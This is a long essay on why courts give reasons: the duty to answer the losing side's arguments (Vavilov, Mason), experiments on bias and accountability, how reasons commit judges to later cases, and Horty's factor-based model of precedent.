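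A useful test of whether a court must answer an argument is whether the argument would have changed the result if it had been right. In *Ruiz Torija*, the tenant argued that the landlord had sued too late. If that was true, the tenant would have kept his bar however good the landlord's other arguments were, so the Spanish court was wrong not to answer him.

Dismissing an argument without explanation may be no better than ignoring it. The legal scholar Paul Daly discusses an Irish example in *Responsive Reasons in Administrative Law*, a post on his blog, Administrative Law Matters. Ireland's planning board had rejected an objector's submission as irrelevant. In *Balz and Heubach v An Bord Pleanála* (2019), the Irish Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a public body must address relevant submissions and explain why it does not accept them. The board had also said that it had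 considered everything it was obliged to consider, which the court likened to "administrative throat-clearing".

Daly thinks Canada has gone furthest. Its leading case, the Supreme Court's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), governs administrative decision-makers, such as tribunals and government officials, not courts. The judges nevertheless thought that reasons serve many of the same purposes in both. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to a couple who turned out to be Russian spies. An official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. Vavilov had argued that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges, which his parents did not have. The official did not answer this argument, and Vavilov won.

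Under *Vavilov*, a decision-maker need not respond to every argument, but must "meaningfully grapple with key issues or central arguments". Daly separates the question of whether the decision-maker responded to a relevant point at all from the question of whether the response was adequate. A reviewing court can check the first without any view about who should have won, while the second takes more judgment.

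A decision can be upheld even if it leaves a lesser point unanswered. Lerners' *Just Be Reasonable*, a note from a Canadian law firm, describes a case in which an adjudicator never mentioned the definition of "allowance" in the federal police force's compensation manual, which supported one side. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld her decision because that side had not made the definition central to its submissions, and the definition would not have settled the matter. A party who wants an answer to a point therefore has to make it prominently.

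### Four arguments left out

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Mason v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) applied this standard to a tribunal that had otherwise reasoned with some care. Earl Mason, a foreign national, fired a gun during an argument in a bar. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, but the case took so long that the charges were stayed. The government then tried to have him declared inadmissible on "security grounds", under a provision about acts of violence that could endanger people in Canada. Nobody alleged that he threatened national security, and the question was whether the provision required such a threat.

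The Immigration Appeal Division, a tribunal, decided that it did not. It read the provision alongside the rest of the statute and looked up "security" in a dictionary. It reasoned that because Parliament had written "the security of Canada" elsewhere, it presumably meant something broader here. It also explained why it disagreed with the one earlier decision on the point. But it did not address four of Mason's written arguments.

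Mason had pointed out that a foreigner with a criminal conviction could ask to stay on compassionate grounds, and could stop being inadmissible after a pardon. Someone inadmissible on security grounds could only try to persuade a minister that his presence was not contrary to the national interest. On the tribunal's reading, Mason would have had more ways to stay if a court had convicted him. He also noted that the test officials must apply when they assess the risks of removing someone is whether a serious criminal is a danger to the public, but whether a person inadmissible on security grounds is a danger to the security of Canada.

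His other two arguments were that without a link to national security, the provision would cover bar and schoolyard fights, and would apply to young offenders, whom Parliament had exempted from removal for most crimes.

The Federal Court of Appeal had upheld the tribunal's decision. The quality of the reasoning as a whole made it confident that the tribunal had considered the missing points of context and found them outweighed. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to assume this. Mason had made those points "core planks" of his case, and the tribunal had addressed other points but not these, which cast doubt on whether it had noticed them. The tribunal's reasons also did not imply an answer to his arguments, whereas the trial judge's stated reasons in *R.E.M.* had implied the missing one.

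The judges then concluded that the only reasonable reading of the provision required a link to national security. They quashed the decision against Mason. They also quashed a deportation order against Seifeslam Dleiow, because the tribunal in his case had simply adopted the same interpretation. The order in *GLAS* survived its poor reasons, but here the neglected arguments helped to show that the answer was wrong. If the tribunal had tried to explain why Parliament would treat an unconvicted man more harshly than a convicted one, it might have found that it could not write a convincing explanation. That is a guess about a single case, and reviewing courts see only the decisions that somebody challenges.

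### Why it helps to hear from an opponent

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a theory of why objections are better coming from someone else. In their view, reasoning evolved for persuading other people and judging their attempts to persuade us. When people produce arguments, they mostly look for support for what they already think, and they stop at the first reason that seems good enough. They are more demanding about other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one can harm them.

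Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested part of this theory in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then assessed arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who did not notice this, 56 per cent rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second. They were more likely to reject it when it was invalid, so they were not just being contrary.

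If this is right, a court divides the work sensibly. The losing side looks for weaknesses in the conclusion, which the judge would probably do half-heartedly, and the judge then assesses what that side has found. But the theory also suggests that once the judge leans towards one side, he may settle for the first reply to the other that looks good enough, because he is then arguing for his own view. Responsiveness should therefore help most if he has to deal with the objections before making up his mind.

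Experiments on "considering the opposite" suggest that even people who have taken a side can benefit from looking at the other one. In a 1979 study, however, people's opinions became more extreme after they read evidence for both sides. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against, and gave them two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Both groups became more extreme, and each found the study it agreed with more convincing.

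Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the exercise in 1984 with new instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first instruction made no detectable difference, but the second removed the bias. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, telling people to consider the opposite again worked better than telling them to be fair. Judges have already promised to be impartial, so telling them to be fair adds little, but requiring them to answer the losing side's arguments gives them something specific to do.

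The study of car experts that Liu cited is by Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000). A researcher posing as a customer showed an old Opel Kadett to 60 German mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth, after suggesting either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Those who heard the higher figure valued the car about 1,000 marks above those who heard the lower one. The researcher told other experts that a friend thought the suggested figure was wrong, and asked them for arguments against it. Among them, the gap was only about 350 marks, so the figure still influenced their valuations, but much less.

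In these experiments people had to think of the opposing considerations themselves, whereas a judge is given them. A judge may therefore see better objections than he would have thought of, but he may also put less effort into them. A 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and a colleague comes closer to a courtroom. According to *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of experiments on judging, they deliberately biased people who were playing the role of judge. These people showed less bias under an adversarial procedure, in which the opposing sides present their own cases, than under an inquisitorial one, in which the court leads the inquiry. This supports letting opponents choose the arguments, but no experiment in Engel's survey tests the duty to answer them.

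### Whether an answer only wins acceptance

The judges in *Vavilov* thought that people may be more likely to feel fairly treated if they receive reasons. Answering the losing side's arguments may only make decisions easier to accept, not better.

Simon and Scurich (2011), in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, asked 700 people to judge three judicial decisions regardless of the outcome. Each decision came with one of four types of reasoning. Participants could not set the outcome aside. Those who agreed with it were satisfied whatever the reasoning, according to Engel's summary. Those who disagreed were more willing to accept the decision if the opinion expressly granted that the losing side had a point.

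A newer study found that people cared much less about the reasoning. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, showed 861 Americans a dashcam video in which police ran a fleeing driver off the road. The participants then read a news report of a court decision for either the driver or the police. In some versions, the court said that the case was difficult, that the loser's main argument was a good point and that the winner had exaggerated, and it mentioned how long it had deliberated. In the others, the court said that the answer was obvious and that anyone would see the facts the same way.

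Liking the outcome raised people's ratings of fairness four times as much as reading the even-handed opinion did. In a second experiment, about an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic, it raised them ten times as much. The even-handed opinion had no effect on how legitimate people thought the courts were. Participants on average answered only two thirds of the questions about the opinion's content correctly, so some may not have read it closely. They were also onlookers, and a litigant whose own argument is at stake may care more about the court's answer to it.

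These findings count against the idea that courts can easily win over people who dislike a decision, but they do not show whether responsiveness improves decisions. Robinson and Evans mostly varied courtesy, and a judge can add "this is a good point" to a finished opinion without thinking about the point. To answer Mason's argument about convicted and unconvicted foreigners, the tribunal would have had to explain how its reading made sense of the statute. An answer like that could be rhetoric too, but it at least makes the judge work on the problem.

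The judge also controls how the loser's argument appears in the opinion. In *The Structure of Judicial Opinions*, Leubsdorf (2001) called an opinion a "condensed quarrel" in which lawyers, earlier judges and sometimes witnesses can be heard, but he acknowledged that the judge's own voice often makes the others hard to hear. A judge who restates an objection in a weaker form can refute it easily. Most readers will not notice the change, but the losing party will, and can show an appeal court the original submission.

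### When the parties miss the best objection

The value of answering the losing side's arguments is limited by the quality of the objections the parties raise. Engel notes that judges depend largely on the parties and their lawyers, who make mistakes of their own. Lawyers tend to be too convinced by the side they represent. In experiments, even people assigned to a side at random can become partisan while believing that they are impartial. A partisan lawyer may work hard for the client and still misjudge which argument worries the judge. Litigants without lawyers may not know that the best argument exists. In philosophy there may be no opposing party, so someone has to supply the objections, and some AI researchers have one model argue against another.

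If the duty covers only what the parties said, an objection they missed goes unanswered. In *Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals*, published on Administrative Law Matters, Daly argues that a tribunal need not address a statute's purpose and context if nobody has presented arguments about them. He advises tribunals to note in their reasons that the parties did not raise these matters. A tribunal could follow this advice, answer every argument the parties made, and still misread the statute.

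The judges in *Mason* faulted the tribunal for not addressing an argument that nobody had presented to it. On the tribunal's reading of the provision, Canada could have returned refugees to countries where they faced persecution, contrary to the Refugee Convention. The tribunal should have considered this because the immigration statute required it to respect Canada's international human rights obligations. In *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*, published in Administrative Law Matters, Daly treats this as a tension in the case law. A tribunal has to show that it listened to the parties, and it also has to obey legal constraints that they never mentioned.

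Courts can also hear from people who are not parties. Amnesty International and the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees were among those that intervened when Mason's case reached the Supreme Court. In *Vavilov*, friends of the court, who make arguments without representing either side, proposed that courts should step in whenever a tribunal's members persistently disagree about what a law means. The judges explained why they rejected the idea.

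But some objections are hard for anyone in the courtroom to make. Fuller imagined a court that holds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing. That crossing may not be special, so the same reasoning would require underpasses along the whole line. Building them all might kill more people, in blasting accidents for example, than would die at the crossings with ordinary warning signs. The people who might die in those accidents are not parties to the case, and nobody knows who they are.

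Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. His example was a collection of paintings left to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so there is no single issue for the two sides to argue. He thought courts should leave the most polycentric problems to managers or to negotiation. But almost every case has some effects that the parties cannot foresee. He believed courts could deal with these as they appeared, if later judges were free to reformulate earlier decisions.

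## Making the decision fit earlier cases

A court that holds Fuller's railway negligent for having no underpass at one crossing has to say why, and its reason will probably apply to every similar crossing on the line. Nearly all reasons apply beyond the case at hand in this way. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained the consequences in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009).

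### Why a reason commits the judge

As Schauer put it, a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one on any other day when rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because her patient has high cholesterol has a reason to prescribe it to others with high cholesterol, although something else about them may outweigh that reason.

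Courts' reasons also apply beyond the case being decided. In *Knight v. Kaiser Co.* (1957), a parent whose son had suffocated under a sand pile argued that it was an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that tempts children onto someone's land. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument by explaining why sand piles in general are not attractive nuisances, so its reasoning applied to other sand piles too.

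If a court also gives a more general reason to support its first one, that reason can apply to even more cases. When the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), it said that such laws restrict privacy. Lawyers could then appeal to privacy in cases that didn't involve contraceptives, and in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the court relied on privacy to strike down a ban on abortion.

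People who give a reason can expect others to hold them to it. If a woman tells a friend that she gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, the friend may ask her to support another charity that does the same. She can point to a difference between the charities, or say that she has no money left, but she owes the friend some answer. Schauer compared giving a reason to making a promise, because other people rely on what a court has said. The commitment is only presumptive, since a later court can distinguish the earlier case or overrule it, as the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. But a lawyer who argues against the court's own words starts at a disadvantage.

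This could improve decisions if judges think about the commitment before they make it. A judge who will have to apply his reason again has a motive to imagine the other cases it covers. If the reason would produce results he could not accept in those cases, he should reconsider either the reason or the decision.

In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court reached a result that may well have been right, but gave a reason that it later proved unwilling to apply. Homeowners had agreed not to sell to buyers of certain races. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds the state but not private people, so the court needed to find that the state had acted. It held that private discrimination becomes state action when a court enforces it. The same reasoning would cover every will with a racist condition and every racially motivated complaint of trespass, but the court never accepted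 that. In later cases about racially restrictive trusts and about protesters at segregated lunch counters, it avoided mentioning *Shelley*.

A court that knows its words will bind it may also decide to say less. Schauer noted that a judge may give a thin explanation because he does not want to settle cases whose facts he cannot foresee, rather than because he is lazy. A duty to give reasons can therefore make judges think harder about future cases, but it can also make them choose narrow reasons, which leave them fewer such cases to consider.

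It is unclear how strongly judges feel bound by earlier reasons. According to *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, precedent rarely constrains the US Supreme Court. One exception was Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Griswold* but accepted it as binding when he voted with the majority in *Roe*. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) report an experiment with real judges in which a weak precedent had no detectable effect on decisions.

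### Dworkin's two tests

Schauer's argument concerns how a reason given today will govern later cases. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was more concerned with the cases already decided. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that a judge should look for the principle that best interprets the law so far, using the tests of fit and justification. Fit is how well the principle accounts for earlier decisions, and justification is how good it is as a matter of political morality. Dworkin compared judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. Each must write a chapter that could belong to the same novel and, among the chapters that could, should choose the one that makes the novel best.

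His main example was an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when her family had a car accident. She heard about it about two hours later and went to the hospital, where she learned that her daughter was dead and saw her husband and other children badly hurt. She sued the careless driver for psychological harm. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered such harm at the scene of an accident or soon afterwards, but not people who found out as she did.

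Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and ability, trying out one principle after another. The principle that only physical injury deserves compensation does not fit the earlier cases, because courts had already compensated people for shock. A principle that allows claims for shock at the scene but never for shock later fits better, but Dworkin thought it drew an arbitrary line that no principle of justice could explain. Of the two better candidates, one makes careless people pay for all the harm they could reasonably have foreseen. The other does the same, except where the cost would be ruinous and out of proportion to their fault. If both fit the earlier cases well enough, Hercules has to decide which is morally better.

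Of the two tests, fit is easier for other people to check. Lawyers who disagree about morality can still look at a list of decisions and see whether a principle accounts for them, but they cannot settle in the same way which of two principles is better. Fit is looser than it first appears, though, because Dworkin allowed a judge to treat some past decisions as mistakes. He gave no formula for how many, so a judge who is attached to a principle can dismiss the cases that don't fit it as errors.

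### Ranking the reasons

The philosopher John Horty gives a more exact account of what it means for a decision to be consistent with earlier ones. In his theory, known as the reason model (Horty 2025), precedents rank reasons by importance, and this ranking binds later courts.

The model is built from factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A case consists of the factors present, the winner and the stated reason, which is one or more of the factors in the winner's favour. By deciding the case, the court ranks its reason above all the factors on the losing side.

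Suppose that L is the set of factors favouring the loser and R is the stated reason, which must consist of factors favouring the winner. The decision ranks R above L and above any smaller selection from L, and the ranking still holds if further factors for the same side are added to R. A body of decisions is consistent if no two of them rank the same pair of reasons in opposite orders. If the existing decisions are consistent, a later court may decide a case in any way that keeps the whole body consistent.

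For example, a visitor is injured by a danger on someone's land and sues the landowner. In Case 1, the danger was hidden, which favours the plaintiff, but there was also a warning sign, which favours the defendant. The court finds for the plaintiff because the danger was hidden. It has therefore ranked a hidden danger above a warning sign.

Case 2 has the same two factors and a new one, since the injured person was trespassing. That favours the defendant. The second court has four possible decisions to consider:

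| Winner of Case 2 and stated reason | Ranking the decision would create | Consistent with Case 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff, because the danger was hidden | Hidden danger above sign and trespass together | Yes |
| Defendant, because of the trespass | Trespass above hidden danger | Yes |
| Defendant, because of the sign and the trespass together | Sign and trespass together above hidden danger | Yes |
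| Defendant, because of the sign | Sign above hidden danger | No |

The defendant can win Case 2, but not because of the sign alone. The first case had both a sign and a hidden danger, and the court held that the danger mattered more. A judge who wants the defendant to win must therefore rely at least partly on the trespass, and must ask whether trespass is important enough to outweigh a hidden danger. If he concludes that it is not, he cannot consistently find for the defendant.

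His choice between the two permissible grounds affects Case 3, in which a hidden danger injures a trespasser and there is no sign. If the court in Case 2 relied on the trespass alone, the defendant must win again. If it relied on the sign and the trespass together, the court in Case 3 may decide either way, because nobody has yet ranked trespass on its own.

Lawyers usually describe distinguishing as changing a rule. The philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson, proposed two conditions for such a change. The later court may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still give the right result in the original case. After Case 1, the rule might be that landowners must pay for injuries caused by hidden dangers. The court in Case 2 can add "unless the injured person was trespassing", because the plaintiff in Case 1 was not trespassing. It cannot add "unless there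 was a warning sign", because there was a sign in Case 1 and the plaintiff would have lost under that exception.

The ranking gave these same answers, and Horty proved in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that the two models are equivalent. His model also explains why Raz's conditions make sense. A court that thinks it can improve a rule may change it only in ways that leave the earlier courts' rankings intact.

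### Narrow reasons and new factors

A court can bind later courts less by stating a narrower reason. Suppose the plaintiff in Case 1 had also been a child, and this counted in his favour. The court could say that he won because the danger was hidden, or because the danger was hidden and he was a child. An adult is later injured by a hidden danger beside a warning sign. If the first court gave the broader reason, the adult must win, because that court ranked hidden dangers above signs. If it gave the narrower reason, the landowner may win because of the sign, since the court ranked only the combination of a hidden danger and a child above a sign.

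The narrowest possible reason lists every factor in the winner's favour. The precedent then binds only in cases at least as strong for the same side, meaning those with all the same factors for that side and no new ones against it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls this the result model. A court that announced only who won would bind later courts to about the same extent, as long as they knew the facts. A broader reason also settles cases that the result alone would leave open, so the model can be used to separate what a court adds by giving a reason from what it settles by deciding the case.

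Judges can state a reason at many levels of generality. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Cardozo held that a carmaker could be liable to a customer who had not bought the car directly from it. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* points out that Cardozo's reason covered manufacturers in general, but he could have limited it to car manufacturers. In principle, he could have limited it to Buick. The facts of the case did not determine which level he should choose.

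A judge can also escape a precedent by finding a new factor in favour of the side that lost before. Under Horty's definitions, this always works if no earlier court has considered the factor. The decision would conflict with precedent only if an earlier court had ranked the opposing reason above a set of factors that included the new one.

Relying on a new factor does create a new commitment. If the judge finds for the landowner because the accident happened after dark, then darkness outranks a hidden danger in later cases too, and he may not like the results. He can reduce the commitment by giving a narrower reason that combines darkness with every other factor on the landowner's side. A determined judge can therefore stay consistent with earlier cases while committing himself to almost nothing in later ones.

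The model cannot prevent this, because it takes the list of factors as given. It would allow a judge to count the colour of the plaintiff's shoes as a factor for the defence. In practice, other lawyers would regard that as absurd, and the losing side would say so on appeal. How much precedent constrains a judge therefore depends on how far lawyers agree about which facts are relevant. Where they disagree, a judge can distinguish almost any earlier case without losing professional respect.

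Earlier cases may also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one case and loses another that was stronger for him, with more factors on his side and fewer against. A third case can then fall between the two, so that one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. The judge cannot decide by fit until somebody says which precedent takes priority, for example because it is more recent or comes from a higher court. The date of a decision and the rank of the court may be good reasons to follow it, but neither shows that the decision was better reasoned.

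### When following the rule seems unjust

Consistency sometimes requires a result that seems unfair to the people in the case. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on whether having to give reasons affects people's readiness to depart from a formal legal rule in a "hard case", where the rule is in notable tension with what seems fair. Many expect that writing reasons, and having to answer for them, makes people deliberate more and keep closer to the rule.

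According to Katz and Zamir, earlier researchers had tested whether giving reasons protects judges from biases, but not whether it changes how they treat hard cases. In his motorcycle case, Liu came close to testing this, but he varied only the order of work and did not compare giving reasons with giving none.

Katz and Zamir also tested how two kinds of precedent affected decisions in later cases, and how giving reasons influenced each effect. In the first kind, an earlier court had departed from the rule in a hard case, and the later case was easy. In the second, an earlier court had followed the rule in an easy case, and the later case was hard.

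Under Horty's model, neither precedent should bind the later decision. A court that departs from a rule to avoid an injustice ranks avoiding the injustice above following the rule. That ranking does not apply to an easy case, which contains no injustice. A court that follows the rule when nothing counts against it has not ranked the rule above anything, so the next court can still hold that an injustice outweighs the rule. People swayed by either precedent are therefore doing something that consistency does not require. Having to give reasons might make them notice how the cases differ, or it might encourage them to rely on the precedent because it is easy to cite.

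As in Liu's motorcycle case, a decision that follows the rule more closely isn't necessarily better, because in a hard case there is a serious argument that the rule gives the wrong answer.

### How one case can distort the rule

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, praised the common law in 1870 because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". On this view, judges see what is at stake more clearly in a real dispute than through abstract speculation. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argued that the opposite may be true. Holmes had warned that great cases and hard cases make bad law, because their vivid facts draw attention away from the other situations the rule will cover. Schauer thought ordinary cases also distract judges in this way, because a judge has to decide the case at hand.

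He drew on psychological research into mental shortcuts, which Sherwin summarises in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006). Facts that come readily to mind seem more common than they are. People start from a figure or fact they have been given and adjust too little. They also define a problem by its most prominent features and overlook others. A judge who has just heard about an injured child is therefore likely to think the case more typical than it is. The judge will also want to be fair to the people in the courtroom, and may choose a reason that gives them the right result but works badly in other cases.

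The same problem affects changes to an existing rule. A rule that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time may be excellent, but the person who comes to court to challenge it probably belongs to the other 1 per cent. A judge who sees only that case may conclude that the rule is faulty and make it worse. Most people covered by a clear rule settle their disputes without a trial, so a clear but bad rule may not come before a judge for years. Precedent then preserves any mistakes judges have made.

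Schauer maintained that this objection applies to giving reasons as well as to making rules, because a court's reason for one decision will guide later cases. If he is right, the generality of reasons can do harm as well as good. Without a duty to give reasons, a judge with an unusual case might make only one odd decision, but if he has to explain it, he also gives later judges a bad reason to follow.

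Sherwin accepted that these biases exist but thought Schauer had overlooked how judges traditionally work. A judge who believes he must take account of precedent has to read the earlier opinions. If a sound rule gives a bad result in the present case and he is tempted to change it, he will normally find among them at least one case in which the rule worked well, and that may be enough to show him that the present case is unusual.

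If no rule applies, a judge looks for analogies, which means reading about other disputes. Sherwin's example is *Edwards v. Sims*, a 1929 Kentucky case in which one person owned the land above part of a cave and another owned the entrance, which lay elsewhere. Earlier courts had held that minerals belong to the owner of the surface above them, and by analogy the cave should too. In Sherwin's view, the analogy is sound only if there is a good reason to give the surface owner everything below, such as that this rule is easy to apply and causes few disputes. It isn't enough that caves and minerals are both underground. She thinks the benefit comes from the search itself, because comparing several sets of facts gives a judge a better idea of what a proposed rule would do. She likened this to reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they agree.

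Her reply is plausible, but she acknowledged that she had no data. The earlier cases are also unrepresentative, because they reached a court, and often an appeal court, only when somebody refused to settle. A judge who reads twenty of them has still not seen the disputes that the rule resolved before they got to court. Surface resemblances may also mislead a judge who writes out his comparisons, as the experiments on analogies suggest. Even so, he does not need a perfect sample to realise that his own case is unusual.

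As a remedy, Schauer and Sherwin both advised courts to decide on narrow grounds until they have seen enough cases to know what a general rule would do. Sherwin added that courts should treat new rules as tentative and hesitate before changing an established one to suit a single litigant. This is sensible, but narrow grounds weaken the discipline that Schauer found in giving reasons, because a judge who rules only on sand piles at construction sites does not have to think about sand piles on beaches.

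### Leaving the rule unstated

Courts sometimes set a precedent and openly decline to state the rule. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a car had killed a child in front of her mother and sister, and both sued for emotional distress. California courts at the time allowed such claims only from people who had been in the "zone of danger", close enough that the car might have hit them. The sister had been in the zone, but the mother had seen the accident from a safe distance. The California Supreme Court found the distinction arbitrary and allowed the mother's claim as well.

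The court dropped the old rule and said that claims should depend on whether the driver could reasonably have foreseen the distress, which no fixed rule could define in advance. It told later courts to consider how near the plaintiff was to the accident, whether she saw it herself and how closely she was related to the victim. Justice Burke dissented, asking how near and how closely related a person would have to be. He complained that trial judges would have to answer these questions, although his colleagues could avoid them.

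Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, uses the case to examine whether courts always owe the public a determinate rule, meaning one that usually lets a competent lawyer tell whether the precedent applies. The argument that they do is based on the rule of law, which holds that people should be able to predict from published law how officials will treat them, without having to study the character of their particular judge. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued on this basis that a court should always formulate a general norm.

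Stevens agrees that judges must decide for reasons and state them, and that the common law should eventually arrive at general norms. But she argues that a judge can sometimes contribute more to that goal by not formulating a norm yet. She also doubts that judges always know which general norm they have applied, or how to put it into words. A judge may be confident that the mother in *Dillon* should recover without knowing whether aunts, neighbours, or people who arrive ten minutes later should too. If he stated a general rule anyway, he would be guessing about cases nobody had argued before him.

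California's experience supports both sides. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), the state's Supreme Court replaced the guidelines with fixed requirements. The claimant must be closely related to the victim, present at the scene and aware at the time that the victim is being injured. By then the court had two decades of cases to learn from, which is how Stevens would hope the law might develop. But until then, grieving families had to sue without knowing whether the law protected them, as Burke had predicted.

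On Horty's model, the court in *Dillon* ranked the mother's closeness to her child, her nearness to the accident and the fact that she saw it, taken together, above the fact that she was never in danger herself. That ranking commits later courts in any case at least as strong as hers, even without a rule. Stevens argues against making courts draw a general line before they know enough to place it, so her argument does not support courts that withhold their reasons.

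### Consistent but wrong

Suppose courts in two countries hear Case 1. One finds for the plaintiff because the danger was hidden, and the other finds for the landowner because there was a sign. Judges in each country then follow their own precedent for fifty years. Both bodies of law are consistent, but they rank the two factors in opposite orders. If one ranking is correct in both countries, one country has been wrong for fifty years, and checking its law for internal consistency would not have revealed the error.

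Chance can also play a part. If two judges on the same court disagree about how much warning signs matter, the one who hears the first case settles the question for both. Even if the second judge has the better view, he needs a new factor or the power to overrule before he can act on it.

Inconsistency is better evidence, because when two courts in the same country rank the sign and the hidden danger in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong, assuming there is a correct ranking. A critic can see this without knowing which court was wrong or having a theory of what landowners owe visitors. But the courts can restore consistency by giving up either decision, and if they give up the correct one, their law will be consistent but wrong. Dworkin would have them ask which principle is morally better. That may be the right question, but it brings back the moral disagreement that checking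 for consistency avoided.

Sherwin acknowledged that following precedent and reasoning by analogy both carry past errors into the future, and that a judge who follows precedent will sometimes reach results he would otherwise reject. She thought courts could limit the damage by treating a rule as binding only after judges have endorsed it in several cases, and by overruling rules that cause more errors than they prevent.

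When courts make the same mistake consistently, people can at least plan around it. A landowner deciding whether to put up a sign or fill in the hole is better off knowing that a sign will not protect him, even if a wiser court would have held that it should. But Sherwin thinks a judge cannot rationally follow a precedent if he is convinced that it gives the wrong result even after allowing for the value of settled law. On this view, the practice of following precedent depends on judges who do so out of habit and training, without examining it too closely.

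## Publishing the reasons for others to criticise

A judge who writes an opinion usually knows that others will read it. The losing side will look for grounds of appeal, and lawyers in later cases will look for something they can use. The duty to give reasons might therefore improve decisions in two ways, both of which Katz and Zamir mention. It makes judges write out their reasons, and it makes them answer for what they wrote.

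Writing reasons and publishing them can have separate effects, because a judge can write reasons that nobody else will see. In Liu's motorcycle case, every judge wrote for the same researcher, so a difference in audience cannot explain why those who wrote their reasons first awarded full compensation more often. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks (2019) credits public reasons with improving decisions, deterring abuses of power and keeping officials closer to the law. But she argues that officials who handle classified matters would also benefit from giving reasons in secret, which would mean that some of the benefit doesn't depend on publication.

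### When expecting an audience helps

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify oneself to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion, they do not know the audience's views, and the audience is interested in how they reach their answer rather than in which answer they reach.

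Tetlock and two colleagues had tested an explanation for this in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*. People who have not yet taken a position can save effort by moving towards their audience's view if they know it. If they do not know it, they have to consider the question from several sides and anticipate objections. People who have already committed themselves put most of their effort into defending what they said. The results supported all three predictions.

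Tetlock said in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He added that people also need to respect the audience.

Courts meet some of these conditions. An American federal trial judge knows from the start that the loser may appeal, and usually does not know which three appeal judges will hear the case. Appeal courts also look at how a judge reached a decision, although they care about the result too. But a judge who knows what the appeal court wants, or an elected judge who knows what voters want, can simply decide that way.

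Posner and Wald both reported that judges mostly settle on a result before they write. By then, the prospect of readers may only make judges defend the result more skilfully, without changing the decision. But judges know from the start of a case that their opinions will be read, and this may make them more careful while they are still undecided.

Experiments have generally favoured judging people on how they decide rather than on their results, but *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of that research, points out things the research overlooks. One danger in a court is that judges learn which steps an appeal court likes to see and describe those steps whether or not they took them.

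Professionals may also respond differently from the people in laboratory studies. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about an advertisement, held with advertising agency staff. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the group they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Judges have such groups too, including colleagues, local lawyers and the officials who decide on promotions.

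### Telling judges that students would read their reasons

Liu tried to measure the effect of readers directly, in an experiment with 57 judges on a five-day training course. The judges read about Zhang Quan, who jumped into a swollen river and saved a drowning boy but then drowned. His father claimed on Zhang's accident insurance, which did not cover deaths from dangers the insured had intentionally created for himself. All the judges decided the case and then wrote their reasons. Before they decided, Liu told about half of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning, without knowing who had written them.

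He predicted that judges who expected readers would follow the contract more closely, so fewer of them would award the father full compensation. There was no detectable difference, as 16 of the 25 judges who expected readers (64 per cent) awarded full compensation, compared with 18 of the 29 who did not (62 per cent). The average awards were 740,909 and 678,571 yuan respectively, a gap that chance could easily produce.

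The experiment had too few judges to rule out much. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24 percentage points fewer full awards among judges who expected readers to about 28 points more. Publicity could have reduced full awards by 20 points, and Liu would probably have missed it. The smallest effect the experiment had a good chance of detecting was roughly 33 points, the size of the change that writing reasons first produced in the motorcycle case.

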